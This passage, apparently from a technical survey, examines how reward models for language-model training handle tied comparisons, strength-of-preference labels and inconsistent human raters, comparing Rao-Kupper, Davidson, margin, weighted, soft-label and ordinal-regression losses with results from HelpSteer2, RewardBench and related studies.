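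P(A beats B) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + 1 + 2νe^(Δ/2))

P(tie) = 2νe^(Δ/2) / (e^Δ + 1 + 2νe^(Δ/2))

where ν sets how common ties are. Deleting ties leaves the odds at e^Δ, so the learned gap is exactly right. Guessing costs more here than under Rao-Kupper. If ν = 1, so that equal answers again tie half the time, forced guesses halve every gap. A change in λ can offset a uniform halving, though.

Repeated judgments of lopsided pairs could help decide between these models. With a true gap of 3, the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3 predicts 11% ties, while Davidson's with ν = 1 predicts 30%. The three raters' counts slightly favour the Rao-Kupper model. With ties excluded, their estimated gaps are 1.57, 1.64 and 1.73, and the rater who tied most often has the largest. Davidson's model predicts no such pattern, but differences this small could easily be chance.

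How ties are counted noticeably changes the conclusions drawn from public chatbot comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) measured how far the win rates of pairs of chatbots lay from 50%. At the tenth percentile, among the closer matches, the distance was 13.3 percentage points without ties and 10.5 points when each tie counted as half a vote for each side. Including ties this way raised the number of votes needed to reliably detect a difference of this size from 186 to 300.

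Deletion also leaves the reward model with no examples of pairs that should score about the same. Chen and colleagues show the effect in machine translation. They had a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores as a near-tie. They then trained policies with DPO and measured the reward gaps on new pairs.

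| Training data and method | Average gap on clear pairs | Average gap on near-ties | Spread of gaps on near-ties (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only, ordinary DPO | 8.2 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| Both kinds, every pair with a winner, ordinary DPO | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Both kinds, near-ties marked as ties, Rao-Kupper | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The policy trained only on clear pairs put very large gaps between nearly tied answers, in both directions. Adding near-ties with a forced winner reduced the gaps but lowered translation quality. Marking them as ties avoided the loss in quality and kept the policy closer to its starting model. Davidson's formula worked about as well. The near-ties came from an automatic score, so the experiment doesn't show how people use a tie button.

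*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used ties from professional annotators, who compared 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos for visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt, and could call a tie on any of the three. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model gave the two videos in many tied pairs quite different scores. On videos it had not trained on, a Rao-Kupper model gave tied videos nearly equal scores and kept the scores far apart where one video clearly won. The paper set θ to 5 by trial and error, which implies that two equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), also on video generation, uses the same model and the same value. Neither paper estimates θ from how its own raters behave, though the three raters above show how much it can vary from person to person.

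### The case for forcing a choice

Wang and colleagues did not let raters say that two answers were equally good, because they wanted to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences. Raters could only choose among three strengths of preference in either direction or say that neither answer was valid.

The Rao-Kupper model gives this argument a mathematical form. A rater who calls a tie may still have a faint impression that A is better, but one too weak to pass the threshold. Suppose that raters who have to choose follow this impression instead of flipping a coin. A then wins whenever the perceived difference is above zero, which has probability σ(Δ). This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so a true gap of 1 is estimated as exactly 1. Forced choice therefore recovers faint impressions that a tie button would have hidden. With θ = 3 and a gap of 1, the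 better answer would win about 62% of the comparisons that would otherwise be ties, compared with 50% from guessing.

To show that raters do see such differences, Wang and colleagues looked at pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness rating. Raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of them, but chance could produce much of this agreement. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar of the three to five judgments they had collected. If every rater had flipped a coin to decide which answer was "slightly better", three raters would all agree 25% of the time. At least three would agree 62.5% of the time among four raters, and always among five. The instruction to prefer the shorter answer would also produce agreement. Some of the preferences must be real, since two equally helpful answers can differ in correctness or clarity, but we can't tell how many from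 this figure.

Some raters plainly did see ties. They wrote in their explanations that the two answers were equal, although the form had no such option.

Wang and colleagues made raters choose, then removed many of the pairs on which the raters disagreed, so most of the closest comparisons never reached the reward model. They dropped the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero, because they considered those labels too uncertain. They also removed the 10% of tasks in which even the three most similar judgments were too far apart, which left 7,118 pairs.

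This filter works well against guessing. When three raters each mark a slight preference at random, they split two to one in 75% of cases, the average rounds to zero, and the pair drops out. But if all three follow the same rule, such as picking the shorter answer, they agree, so the pair stays in the data and looks like a confident judgment. Filtering by agreement therefore removes most random tie-breaks, which only shrink the reward gaps, and keeps those that follow a shared rule, which bias them.

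### What a draw means

All of this assumes that a tie means two answers are about equally good. Chatbot arenas, websites where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or a draw, make a related assumption. They usually treat a draw as a sign that the models are equally able, and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption.

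Draws made up 30% to 40% of the roughly 160,000 votes in the three datasets that Tang and colleagues studied. They ran four rating systems through the votes in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. When they skipped the updates after draws, accuracy improved slightly, by 1% to 3% in relative terms, even though the systems still had to predict the draws. On one dataset, for example, the Bradley-Terry system's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data.

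The questions seem to explain part of this. In a sample of 3,000 that GPT-4.1 rated for difficulty and objectivity, draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the two models' ratings had little effect on the chance of a draw.

Lee finds a much stronger link between draws and closely matched models. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% for pairs whose win rates were within 10 points of even. The two analyses use different data, as the much lower share of ties suggests. They also measure closeness differently, since Lee uses the results between the two models and the other analysis uses overall ratings. It isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

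The conflict matters less than it seems for reward models, because they compare answers rather than the models that wrote them. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris. The draw is weak evidence of which model is more able, but a tie label correctly records that the two answers are equally good. It can therefore make sense to ignore draws in a leaderboard and still use tie labels to train a reward model.

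Tie labels can cover quite different situations. *SoliReward* (2025), on video generation, keeps ties between two good videos but not between two bad ones, on the grounds that treating two bad videos as equal makes the reward model worse at telling videos apart. *EditReward* (2025), on image editing, describes overall ties in which each image is often better on a different criterion. It includes each such pair in the training data twice, once as a win for each image. If the reward model gives each image a single score, this pulls the gap between the two scores towards zero, just as half a win for each would, and loses the information about which image was better on which criterion.

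## What is lost when "much better" and "slightly better" get the same label?

When a label records only the winner, a reward model's estimate of the strength of a preference depends on how often raters disagree. But raters may all agree about a trivial difference and split over a serious error that some of them miss, and the learned reward then gives more weight to the trivial difference. Several formulas let developers train on the preference strengths that raters report. These formulas can correct the bias, but their measured gains on benchmarks are small and vary with the model and the data.

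### Two unanimous verdicts

Wang and colleagues gave the HelpSteer2 raters an example of each preference strength. In the "slightly better" example, both answers explain photosynthesis correctly, but the preferred one has better formatting and a few more facts. In the "much better" example, the prompt asks for four actions that increase oxygen emissions, marked with lower-case letters starting from d. The preferred answer complies, while the other uses capital letters and recommends exercise on the grounds that breathing harder releases oxygen.

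Suppose every rater picks the better answer in two pairs, one where it is much better and one where it is slightly better. If the developer records only which answer won, both pairs get the same label and the same loss term, so training pushes both reward gaps up equally hard. Without dissenting votes, nothing in the loss makes one gap stop growing before the other.

Merging the two labels affects much of the data. Among the HelpSteer2 pairs with a winner, about 43% had only a slight preference on average. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar loss at Meta, where the Llama 3 team collected four strengths of preference, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the pairs rated at the bottom two.

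### What repeated votes and similar pairs can recover

With binary labels, a gap can get its size only from repeated judgments of the same pair or from generalisation across similar pairs.

Estimating a win rate by labeling the same pair repeatedly takes many labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate how many are needed to get within ten percentage points. For win rates between 30% and 70%, the number ranges from 28 labels at 75% confidence to 97 at 95% confidence. Even that precision leaves the size of a large gap uncertain, since a win rate of 85%, plus or minus ten points, fits any reward gap from 1.10 to 2.94.

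Generalisation is cheaper, and it partly works. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, which has one binary label per pair, and had GPT-4 judge 512 of the training pairs twelve times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps in learned reward, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half, compared with fewer than 40% among the fifth with the smallest gaps. The gaps therefore carry some information about how clear-cut a pair is, although GPT-4's agreement with itself is only a stand-in for agreement between people.

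If each label is an independent draw from the raters' opinions, using one label per pair adds noise rather than bias. An answer that 60% of raters prefer is labeled the loser 40% of the time, but over many similar pairs its share of wins approaches 60%. Lin and colleagues instead treat the single label as a source of bias in the loss, and propose dropping the pairs with small gaps.

Majority voting does distort the gaps. If a share p of raters prefers A, the chance that at least two out of three pick it is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). A share of 60% becomes 64.8%, and 90% becomes 97.2%. A developer who keeps only the majority verdict then fits these larger shares:

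| Share of raters who pick the better answer | Gap from individual votes | Gap from majorities of three | Gap from majorities of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

Combining raters' votes into one majority label preserves the order of the answers but stretches the gaps between their scores unevenly. With three raters, very small gaps grow by half and very large ones nearly double. A bigger panel makes this worse because, for almost every pair, its majority would pick the same answer nearly every time. Recording each vote separately avoids the problem and requires no extra votes.

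Even a careful count of votes measures only how widely raters agree, and an improvement can be obvious without being important. Suppose better formatting wins 90% of comparisons because anyone can see it, while correcting a factual error wins only 75% because a quarter of raters miss the error. The fitted reward gaps are 2.20 for the formatting and 1.10 for the correction. If the two effects add up, a well-formatted answer with the error outscores a plain, correct one by 1.10, which is a directional bias. The raters who noticed the error might well have called the correct answer "much better", but their labels record only which answer they preferred.

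### Four ways to use the strength

**A margin inside the loss.** Meta's Llama 2 researchers subtracted a number from the gap:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

Wang and colleagues set the margin m to 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Llama 2 team tried 0, 1, 2 and 3 for its four levels of preference strength. When m is 3, a "much better" pair with a reward gap of 3 has a loss of 0.69, the same loss that the plain formula gives a pair with no gap. The developer therefore decides in advance that each step up in strength should widen the reward gap by one point.

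**A weight outside the loss.** Wang and colleagues introduced a version that multiplies the loss:

loss = −w log σ(Δ)

Giving a "much better" comparison a weight of w = 3 has the same effect as entering it three times. It doesn't specify how much larger the reward gap should be for "much better" than for "slightly better". If the raters on both sides of a pair report the same strength, the weights cancel and the fitted gap doesn't change. The weights matter when one side reports a stronger preference. Suppose 40% of raters call A much better and 60% call B slightly better. The weighted votes are 1.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so A's fitted reward is 0.69 above B's, whereas without weights it is 0.41 below. Reversing the ranking is an improvement if the minority spotted an error, but a mistake if they just use stronger words.

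**Soft labels.** A soft label turns each strength into a target win rate q:

loss = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

Afsharrad and colleagues trace this use to Apple's researchers and give 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% as example values for four strengths. A single label now has a finite target, which is the gap that matches a win rate of q. The target is 1.10 for "slightly better" at 75%, 1.73 for "better" at 85%, and 2.94 for the strongest label at 95%. The step from "better" to the strongest label is nearly twice the step from "slightly better" to "better", only because of the percentages the developer picked.

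Liu and colleagues propose giving these percentages a meaning by telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Individual raters can be wrong about this, as long as their labels average out to the true share. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, the average is right when 60% of raters say A is better and 40% call a tie. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition in which 787 guesses at an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than its actual weight.

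That assumption fails when raters use the words in their everyday sense. Wang and colleagues told their raters to choose "slightly better" when the difference is minor or a matter of taste. If everyone notices the same minor difference, every label stands for 75% even though 100% of people prefer the same answer. The soft label then understates how many people prefer the answer, but it may describe more accurately how much better the answer is. Entering ties as 50% causes a related problem if raters behave as the Rao-Kupper model describes, because it shrinks the gaps exactly as random guessing does.

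**Learned thresholds.** Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered labels, estimates the distances from the data. Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to reward models, with a threshold ζ for each strength:

P(A wins by strength k or more) = σ(Δ − ζₖ)

With one strength, this is the Rao-Kupper model, and ζ₁ is log θ. With three, the probability that a rater picks the middle one, "better", is σ(Δ − ζ₂) − σ(Δ − ζ₃). Training fits the thresholds together with the reward model, so the steps between strengths can be unequal. Liu and colleagues had objected that extending the Rao-Kupper model to more strengths would leave developers with several parameters to tune. Learning the thresholds mostly answers that objection, because developers don't have to set them by hand.

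The method assumes that all raters use the same thresholds between labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". Afsharrad and colleagues prove that, once a model places every training pair in the right interval, scaling up all rewards and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large thresholds, and the developer has to choose how strong the penalty is.

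The next table shows each method applied to the example of the formatting and the factual error. The assumptions are that raters call every formatting difference "slightly better", that raters who notice the error call the correct answer "much better", and that raters who miss it call the other answer "slightly better".

| Method | Gap for better formatting | Gap for correcting the error |
|---|---|---|
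| Plain Bradley-Terry | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Margin of 1, 2 or 3 | 3.10 | 3.71 |
| Weight of 1, 2 or 3 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Soft labels of 75%, 85% or 95% | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Ordinal regression, thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5 | 0.83 | 3.24 |

Since λ can offset the overall scale, only the ratio between the two columns matters. The plain fit makes formatting worth twice as much as the correction. Weighting makes them equal, and ordinal regression with these thresholds makes the correction worth almost four times as much as formatting. Real training would estimate the thresholds. The same votes and reported strengths give different rewards depending on how the developer converts the strength labels into reward differences.

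### The HelpSteer2 comparison

Wang and colleagues tested the margin and the weight against the plain formula, using the labels from their seven-option form. They had 6,766 pairs for training after filtering. They also trained a regression model to predict the helpfulness ratings, from 0 to 4, that raters had given each answer. Every model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The test was RewardBench, a 2024 set of 2,985 tasks. A reward model passes a task if it scores the better of two answers higher, and the overall result is the mean of four category scores. The table leaves out the fourth category, ordinary chat, where all seven models scored at least 97%.

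| Training method | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain, started from the regression model | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Margin, started from the regression model | 93.0 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
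| Weighted, started from the regression model | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them. They attribute the margin loss's weaker result to how it treats correct predictions. If raters say "much better" and the model scores the right answer higher by 1, the margin loss is still 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the weighted loss, so training may disturb predictions that are already right. If the model makes a serious mistake and scores the wrong answer higher by 3, the weighted loss is larger, at 9.15 compared with 6.00.

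The overall scores are too close to show much about which method is better. A score of about 92% on 2,985 tasks has a standard error of roughly half a point, even if every task counts equally. Comparing models on the same tasks removes some of that uncertainty, but without repeated training runs, we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which models to report, taking the highest-scoring version for each method from three learning rates and up to four saved versions of each run. When they removed training prompts that also appear in RewardBench, the best score in the table fell from 93.7 to 93.3.

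The plain and margin losses have identical totals but differ widely on individual categories. The margin loss scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning, so an average over different categories could have put either one ahead. The weighted loss beat the plain loss by 3.2 points on hard chat, which is more informative because that category tests whether models can tell good answers from very good ones. But a plain Bradley-Terry model that started from the regression model gained almost as much there. That model got information about preference strength from the ratings, which suggests that the information matters more than the particular loss.

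RewardBench also checks only the order of two answers. A reward model could give "slightly better" and "much better" pairs the same reward gap and still get a perfect score, so the benchmark can't directly show whether the model has learned how strong a preference is.

The researchers used DPO to train policies with the plain, margin and weighted losses. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, the three policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9. Each score is uncertain by nearly three points in either direction, so the experiment detected no difference between them.

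### Finer labels in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested how much detail a label needs. Collecting the same human judgments on several scales would have been costly, so they simulated them. They took 80,000 pairs and a reward model with 27 billion parameters that had trained on those pairs, and turned its scores into probabilities. From these they drew binary labels, three-level labels with a tie, and five-level labels. They then trained two small models on each set, and on the exact probabilities, with five runs per condition. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench:

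| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie, and the two extra levels added little or nothing. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, binary labels already gave 93% to 94%, and finer labels added at most half a percentage point.

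The results fit the researchers' theory. If labels at every level of detail average out to the true share, all the scales lead to the same reward with unlimited data, and finer scales reduce noise when data is limited. But the simulated labels meet that condition because of how they were generated. The small models also learned from the probabilities of a model that ranked first on RewardBench at the time. The experiment shows that less noisy labels help, but it didn't test whether people can supply them.

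In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues held the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. RewardBench accuracy showed no steady trend between 0% and 75% ties. The Llama model scored 76.6% with no ties, 75.5% with 50% ties and 77.5% with 75% ties. The Gemma model rose from 83.2% with no ties to a peak of 84.9% with 25% ties. When every pair was a tie, both models scored below chance, since the loss is smallest when every answer gets the same score.

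Ties had a much larger effect on the size of the gaps. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the large model's probabilities, using a loss on which a constant guess of 50% scores 0.69. Without ties, the Llama model scored 1.04 and Gemma 6.48, both worse than the constant guess, even though they put more than 92% of held-out pairs in the right order. With a quarter of the data tied, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. A reward model can thus have high ranking accuracy while being badly wrong about how far apart the answers are.

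### The 2026 follow-ups

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods on human labels. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3. The table averages the results over all six combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
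| Ordinal regression, same thresholds in both directions | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Ordinal regression has the best average on both benchmarks, but it comes first in only three of the six settings on RewardBench and four of the six on RM-Bench. Soft labels have the worst averages but win one setting outright. Weighting beats the margin on one benchmark and loses to it on the other, so the advantage Wang and colleagues found for weighting does not carry over reliably.

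Each result comes from a single random seed, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. In one test, the researchers shifted training labels by one level, and RewardBench scores ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. They describe performance as essentially unchanged. If so, differences of up to four points can mean very little, and so can ordinal regression's average lead over weighting, which is less than two points.

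The researchers also tested whether the models had learned the strength of preferences by having them predict the label for 448 held-out pairs. Ordinal regression predicted the exact level for 29.7% of pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. For the other methods, the researchers fitted thresholds after training, and the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. If the held-out pairs resemble the whole of HelpSteer2, always guessing a tie would get about 22% exactly right and 55% within one level, which is better than the other methods but clearly worse than ordinal regression. Ordinal regression got 60.2% exactly right on its training pairs, though, so much of what it learned about strength did not carry over to new pairs.

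On RewardBench, ordinal regression misranked 282 pairs, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. The average reward gap on misranked pairs also fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Smaller errors would matter in policy training, where confidently wrong rewards do the most damage. But some of the drop may only be a change of scale, because the penalty on thresholds keeps all the rewards small.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) infers the strength of a preference from labels on single answers. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every score on a fixed scale, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that A's score is higher. Training can also use labels that call each answer good, normal or bad. The model then learns to score a good answer far above a bad one, but to keep both scores near the top when one good answer beats another.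 Across four model sizes, the quality labels raised the average on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, but they lowered the RewardBench score at all four sizes, by up to 2.4 points. The paper leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of "known data contamination issues", which is another reason to be careful with the HelpSteer2 comparison.

### Are strength labels too noisy to use?

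Rater agreement on the raw HelpSteer2 preferences was 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The measure penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance, so near misses barely lower it, and 0.489 suggests that raters often disagreed by a lot. If raters can't agree on how strong a preference is, training on that strength might add more noise than information.

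The instructions make some disagreement likely. In the example for "better", both answers list benefits of renewable energy, and one is preferred because it gives additional information. In the example for "slightly better", which is about photosynthesis, one answer is preferred for a similar reason and for its formatting, so a careful rater could reasonably swap the two labels.

One response is to filter the judgments. Wang and colleagues raised agreement to 0.843 by removing outliers and pairs with widely spread judgments, and to 0.878 by also dropping pairs whose judgments averaged to zero. These figures overstate the improvement, because picking the most similar judgments would raise agreement even among random labels. The benchmark results are better evidence that the filter helps. The best model scored 93.7 on RewardBench with the filter, 92.7 with the widely spread pairs kept in, and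 92.3 with all the judgments.

Another response is to weight comparisons by preference strength, which gives the least influence to slight preferences, probably the labels that raters most often get wrong. The helpfulness ratings give some reason to trust the strong labels. Strong preferences went with a helpfulness difference of 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.90 overall. But the same people gave the ratings and the preferences in one sitting, so a misreading would have affected both.

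Afsharrad and colleagues tested noise by replacing labels at random. With a quarter of the labels replaced, their ordinal model did as well as with clean data, and with half replaced it still learned something useful. They also found that one-level shifts did no harm, because the thresholds can adjust to them. Neither test covers two raters who describe the same difference differently, one as "much better" and the other as "slightly better." If one group of raters habitually uses stronger words, a single set of thresholds can't correct for it, and a weighted loss gives that group up to three times as much influence over the reward.

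## What if some raters are more consistent than others?

If every rater were equally error-prone about everything, the learned reward gaps would all shrink or stretch by the same factor, which would do no harm. But a mix of careful raters and guessers compresses large gaps much more than small ones, and raters who judge one quality more reliably than another bias the reward towards that quality. Some models estimate each rater's reliability from the labels. In simulations, these models help a lot when some raters guess or answer backwards, but they help only a little on ordinary human data, and they can treat a minority view as error.

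### A number for consistency

A small change to the Bradley-Terry formula adds rater consistency, β:

P(A beats B) = σ(βΔ)

A rater with β = 0 picks at random. If A is truly better by 1, a rater with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time and a rater with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. (The BayesJudge model used the same letter for a position effect, which is a different quantity.)

We can estimate only the product βΔ from votes. A win rate of 73% fits a gap of 1 with β = 1, a gap of 2 with β = 0.5, or a gap of 0.5 with β = 2. More votes make the estimate of the product more precise but don't separate β from Δ. Asking the same rater again doesn't help, because the second verdict depends on the same product. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, state the general rule that multiplying every reward by a constant and dividing every β by the same constant leaves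 the probability of the data unchanged.

Standard training gets around this by setting β to 1 for every rater. If all raters had β = 3, every learned gap would be three times too large, and tripling the KL penalty λ would cancel the error. In the next three cases, no single factor can correct the gaps.

### Half the raters guess

Suppose half the raters have β = 3 and the other half guess at random. The better answer's overall win rate is ½σ(3Δ) + ¼. The guessers pick the worse answer half the time, no matter how obvious the difference is, so the win rate can't exceed 75%.

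| True gap Δ | Win rate among careful raters | Overall win rate | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 65.9% | 0.66 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 74.9% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 75.0% | 1.10 |

The reward model learns a gap only about an eighth larger for a true gap of 3 than for a true gap of 1. It slightly overestimates small gaps because the careful raters are more consistent than training assumes (β = 1).

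Uneven attenuation can reverse the order of answers that nobody compared directly, even though the better answer still comes out ahead in every pair that raters compared. Suppose answer A has one big advantage over a plain answer, worth 3, while answer B has two small ones, worth 1 each. A should lead B by 1. If the reward model learned each advantage from separate pairs and adds them up, A gets 1.10 and B gets 1.95, so B leads by 0.85.

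As with position effects, the gaps don't add up, so a Bradley-Terry model can't fit them all exactly. For three answers spaced 1 apart, the win rates imply a gap of 0.98 between neighboring answers but only 1.09 between the best and the worst. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted gaps are 0.71 and 1.42. The model then predicts that the best answer beats the worst 80% of the time, when it actually wins 75%.

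Guessers may also be concentrated on certain kinds of prompts. If they rate most of the coding prompts, for example, the reward gaps on coding shrink compared with those on other prompts, and the policy gets a weaker push to improve its code. If the developer can identify the guessers, dropping them would solve all of these problems. The remaining votes would give gaps of 3 and 9 for true gaps of 1 and 3, and a larger λ would offset the common factor of 3.

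### Raters judge fluency better than accuracy

Like formatting, fluency is easier to judge than accuracy. Suppose raters judge fluency with β = 2 and accuracy with β = 0.5. An answer that is one unit more fluent wins 88% of comparisons, and one that is one unit more accurate wins 62%. The standard fit turns these win rates into reward gaps of 2 and 0.5, so improving fluency raises the reward four times as much as an equal improvement in accuracy.

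This is a directional bias. Suppose A is more fluent by 1 and B is more accurate by 3. B is the better answer by 2, but A's learned reward is higher by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. As with a bias towards length, neither more labels nor a different λ would correct the order.

A developer can't detect the mistake from the labels alone. Accurate answers might win only 62% of the time because raters often miss errors, or because they notice them and don't much care. Both explanations give the same product βΔ. To find out which is right, the developer could give some raters sources and enough time to check every claim. If accurate answers then won far more often, the original raters had been missing errors.

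### Raters never err

When raters are perfectly consistent, every verdict is unanimous and the loss has no minimum, because a larger gap always lowers it. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The fitted gap therefore depends on how long training runs, not on what raters think. If gradient descent adjusts a single gap directly, ten times as many steps add roughly 2.3 to it, whichever pair it belongs to.

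The KL penalty doesn't solve this. Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of writing A rather than B by e^(Δ/λ), where Δ is the reward gap between them and λ is the weight on the penalty. With λ = 1, a gap of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, and a gap of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. For any fixed λ, a large enough gap makes the policy almost never write B, even if raters thought B was almost as good.

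Ordinary raters can produce the same problem when there are few labels. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all agree 52% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Pooling similar pairs usually protects a reward model, because contrary votes on some pairs limit the gaps on others. The model loses that protection if it memorises individual pairs.

A developer can stop training early, penalise large rewards, or replace each verdict with a soft label. All three keep the estimates finite, but they treat every unanimous pair alike, so they don't recover the missing information.

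### How much does consistency vary?

The best evidence on variation between people comes from ratings of single items. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two public datasets that use 100-point scales. People scored chatbot responses in PRISM, and 100 people scored how harmful prompts were in PluriHarms.

Some people in PRISM scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases the two scores differed by at least 15 points, and the average difference was 35. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference to report. Having no real preference isn't quite the same as having a low β. A greeting offers almost nothing to judge, so erratic scores on it don't show how the same person would treat a serious error. The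 44 cases also don't show how often people contradict themselves, since the researchers selected them for their large differences.

The broader figures for PRISM are hard to interpret. The main text reports 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.9%), but an appendix using the same similarity threshold reports 24,138 out of 43,933 (54.9%), and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the larger set includes different responses to the same prompt, many of the score differences would be justified.

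In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's scores on three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to one version of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. There were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but differences that large are hard to explain by wording alone.

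The researchers claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of that person's scores drawn at random. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11.

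The paper doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. They add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure may be their sum. If so, filtering out the less consistent half flips only 17 prompts, or about 11%. Filtering out a random half would flip some borderline prompts too, and the researchers report no such baseline.

The ratio is also a poor measure of consistency, because it shows how well a prompt's theme predicts a person's scores. Someone who scores a harmless question about computer security at 10 and a request to break into a bank at 95 has a high variance within one theme, even if they would give the same scores next week. Asking people to score the same prompts twice would measure consistency better.

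The more consistent half also scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm on average, so filtering makes the verdicts stricter and possibly less noisy. The added strictness matters much less for pairwise comparisons than for ratings, because a rater who is 13 points more lenient about everything still picks the same answer as less harmful. So neither the 13 points nor the 18.6% carries over directly to a reward model trained on comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve such a model.

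Consistency varied more between harm themes than between raters. When the researchers modelled their inconsistency ratio, the variance between themes was 0.036, compared with 0.008 between raters. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the differences. Part of the theme effect may come from the scale, since scores can't vary much in a theme where nearly every prompt deserves close to 100. Still, the pattern looks more like the fluency and accuracy example than like a group in which a few raters are guessing, and removing individual raters wouldn't fix it.

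Two crowdsourced datasets that Shejole and colleagues use for testing also suggest that harder tasks produce less reliable comparisons. Workers chose the older of two faces in one dataset and the harder of two reading passages in the other. A standard Bradley-Terry fit put 79.0% of face pairs in the right order but only 68.0% of passage pairs, although both datasets have about 25 comparisons per item. But the passages may be closer together in difficulty than the faces are in age, so smaller true gaps, rather than a lower β, could explain the lower accuracy.

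### Drift within a session

Raters' preferences may also change as they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful or distressing work gradually shifts these preferences, for instance towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Their paper makes five predictions and describes a method for auditing models, but includes no measurements of raters. Most of the evidence it cites about psychological strain comes from content moderation, not preference comparisons.

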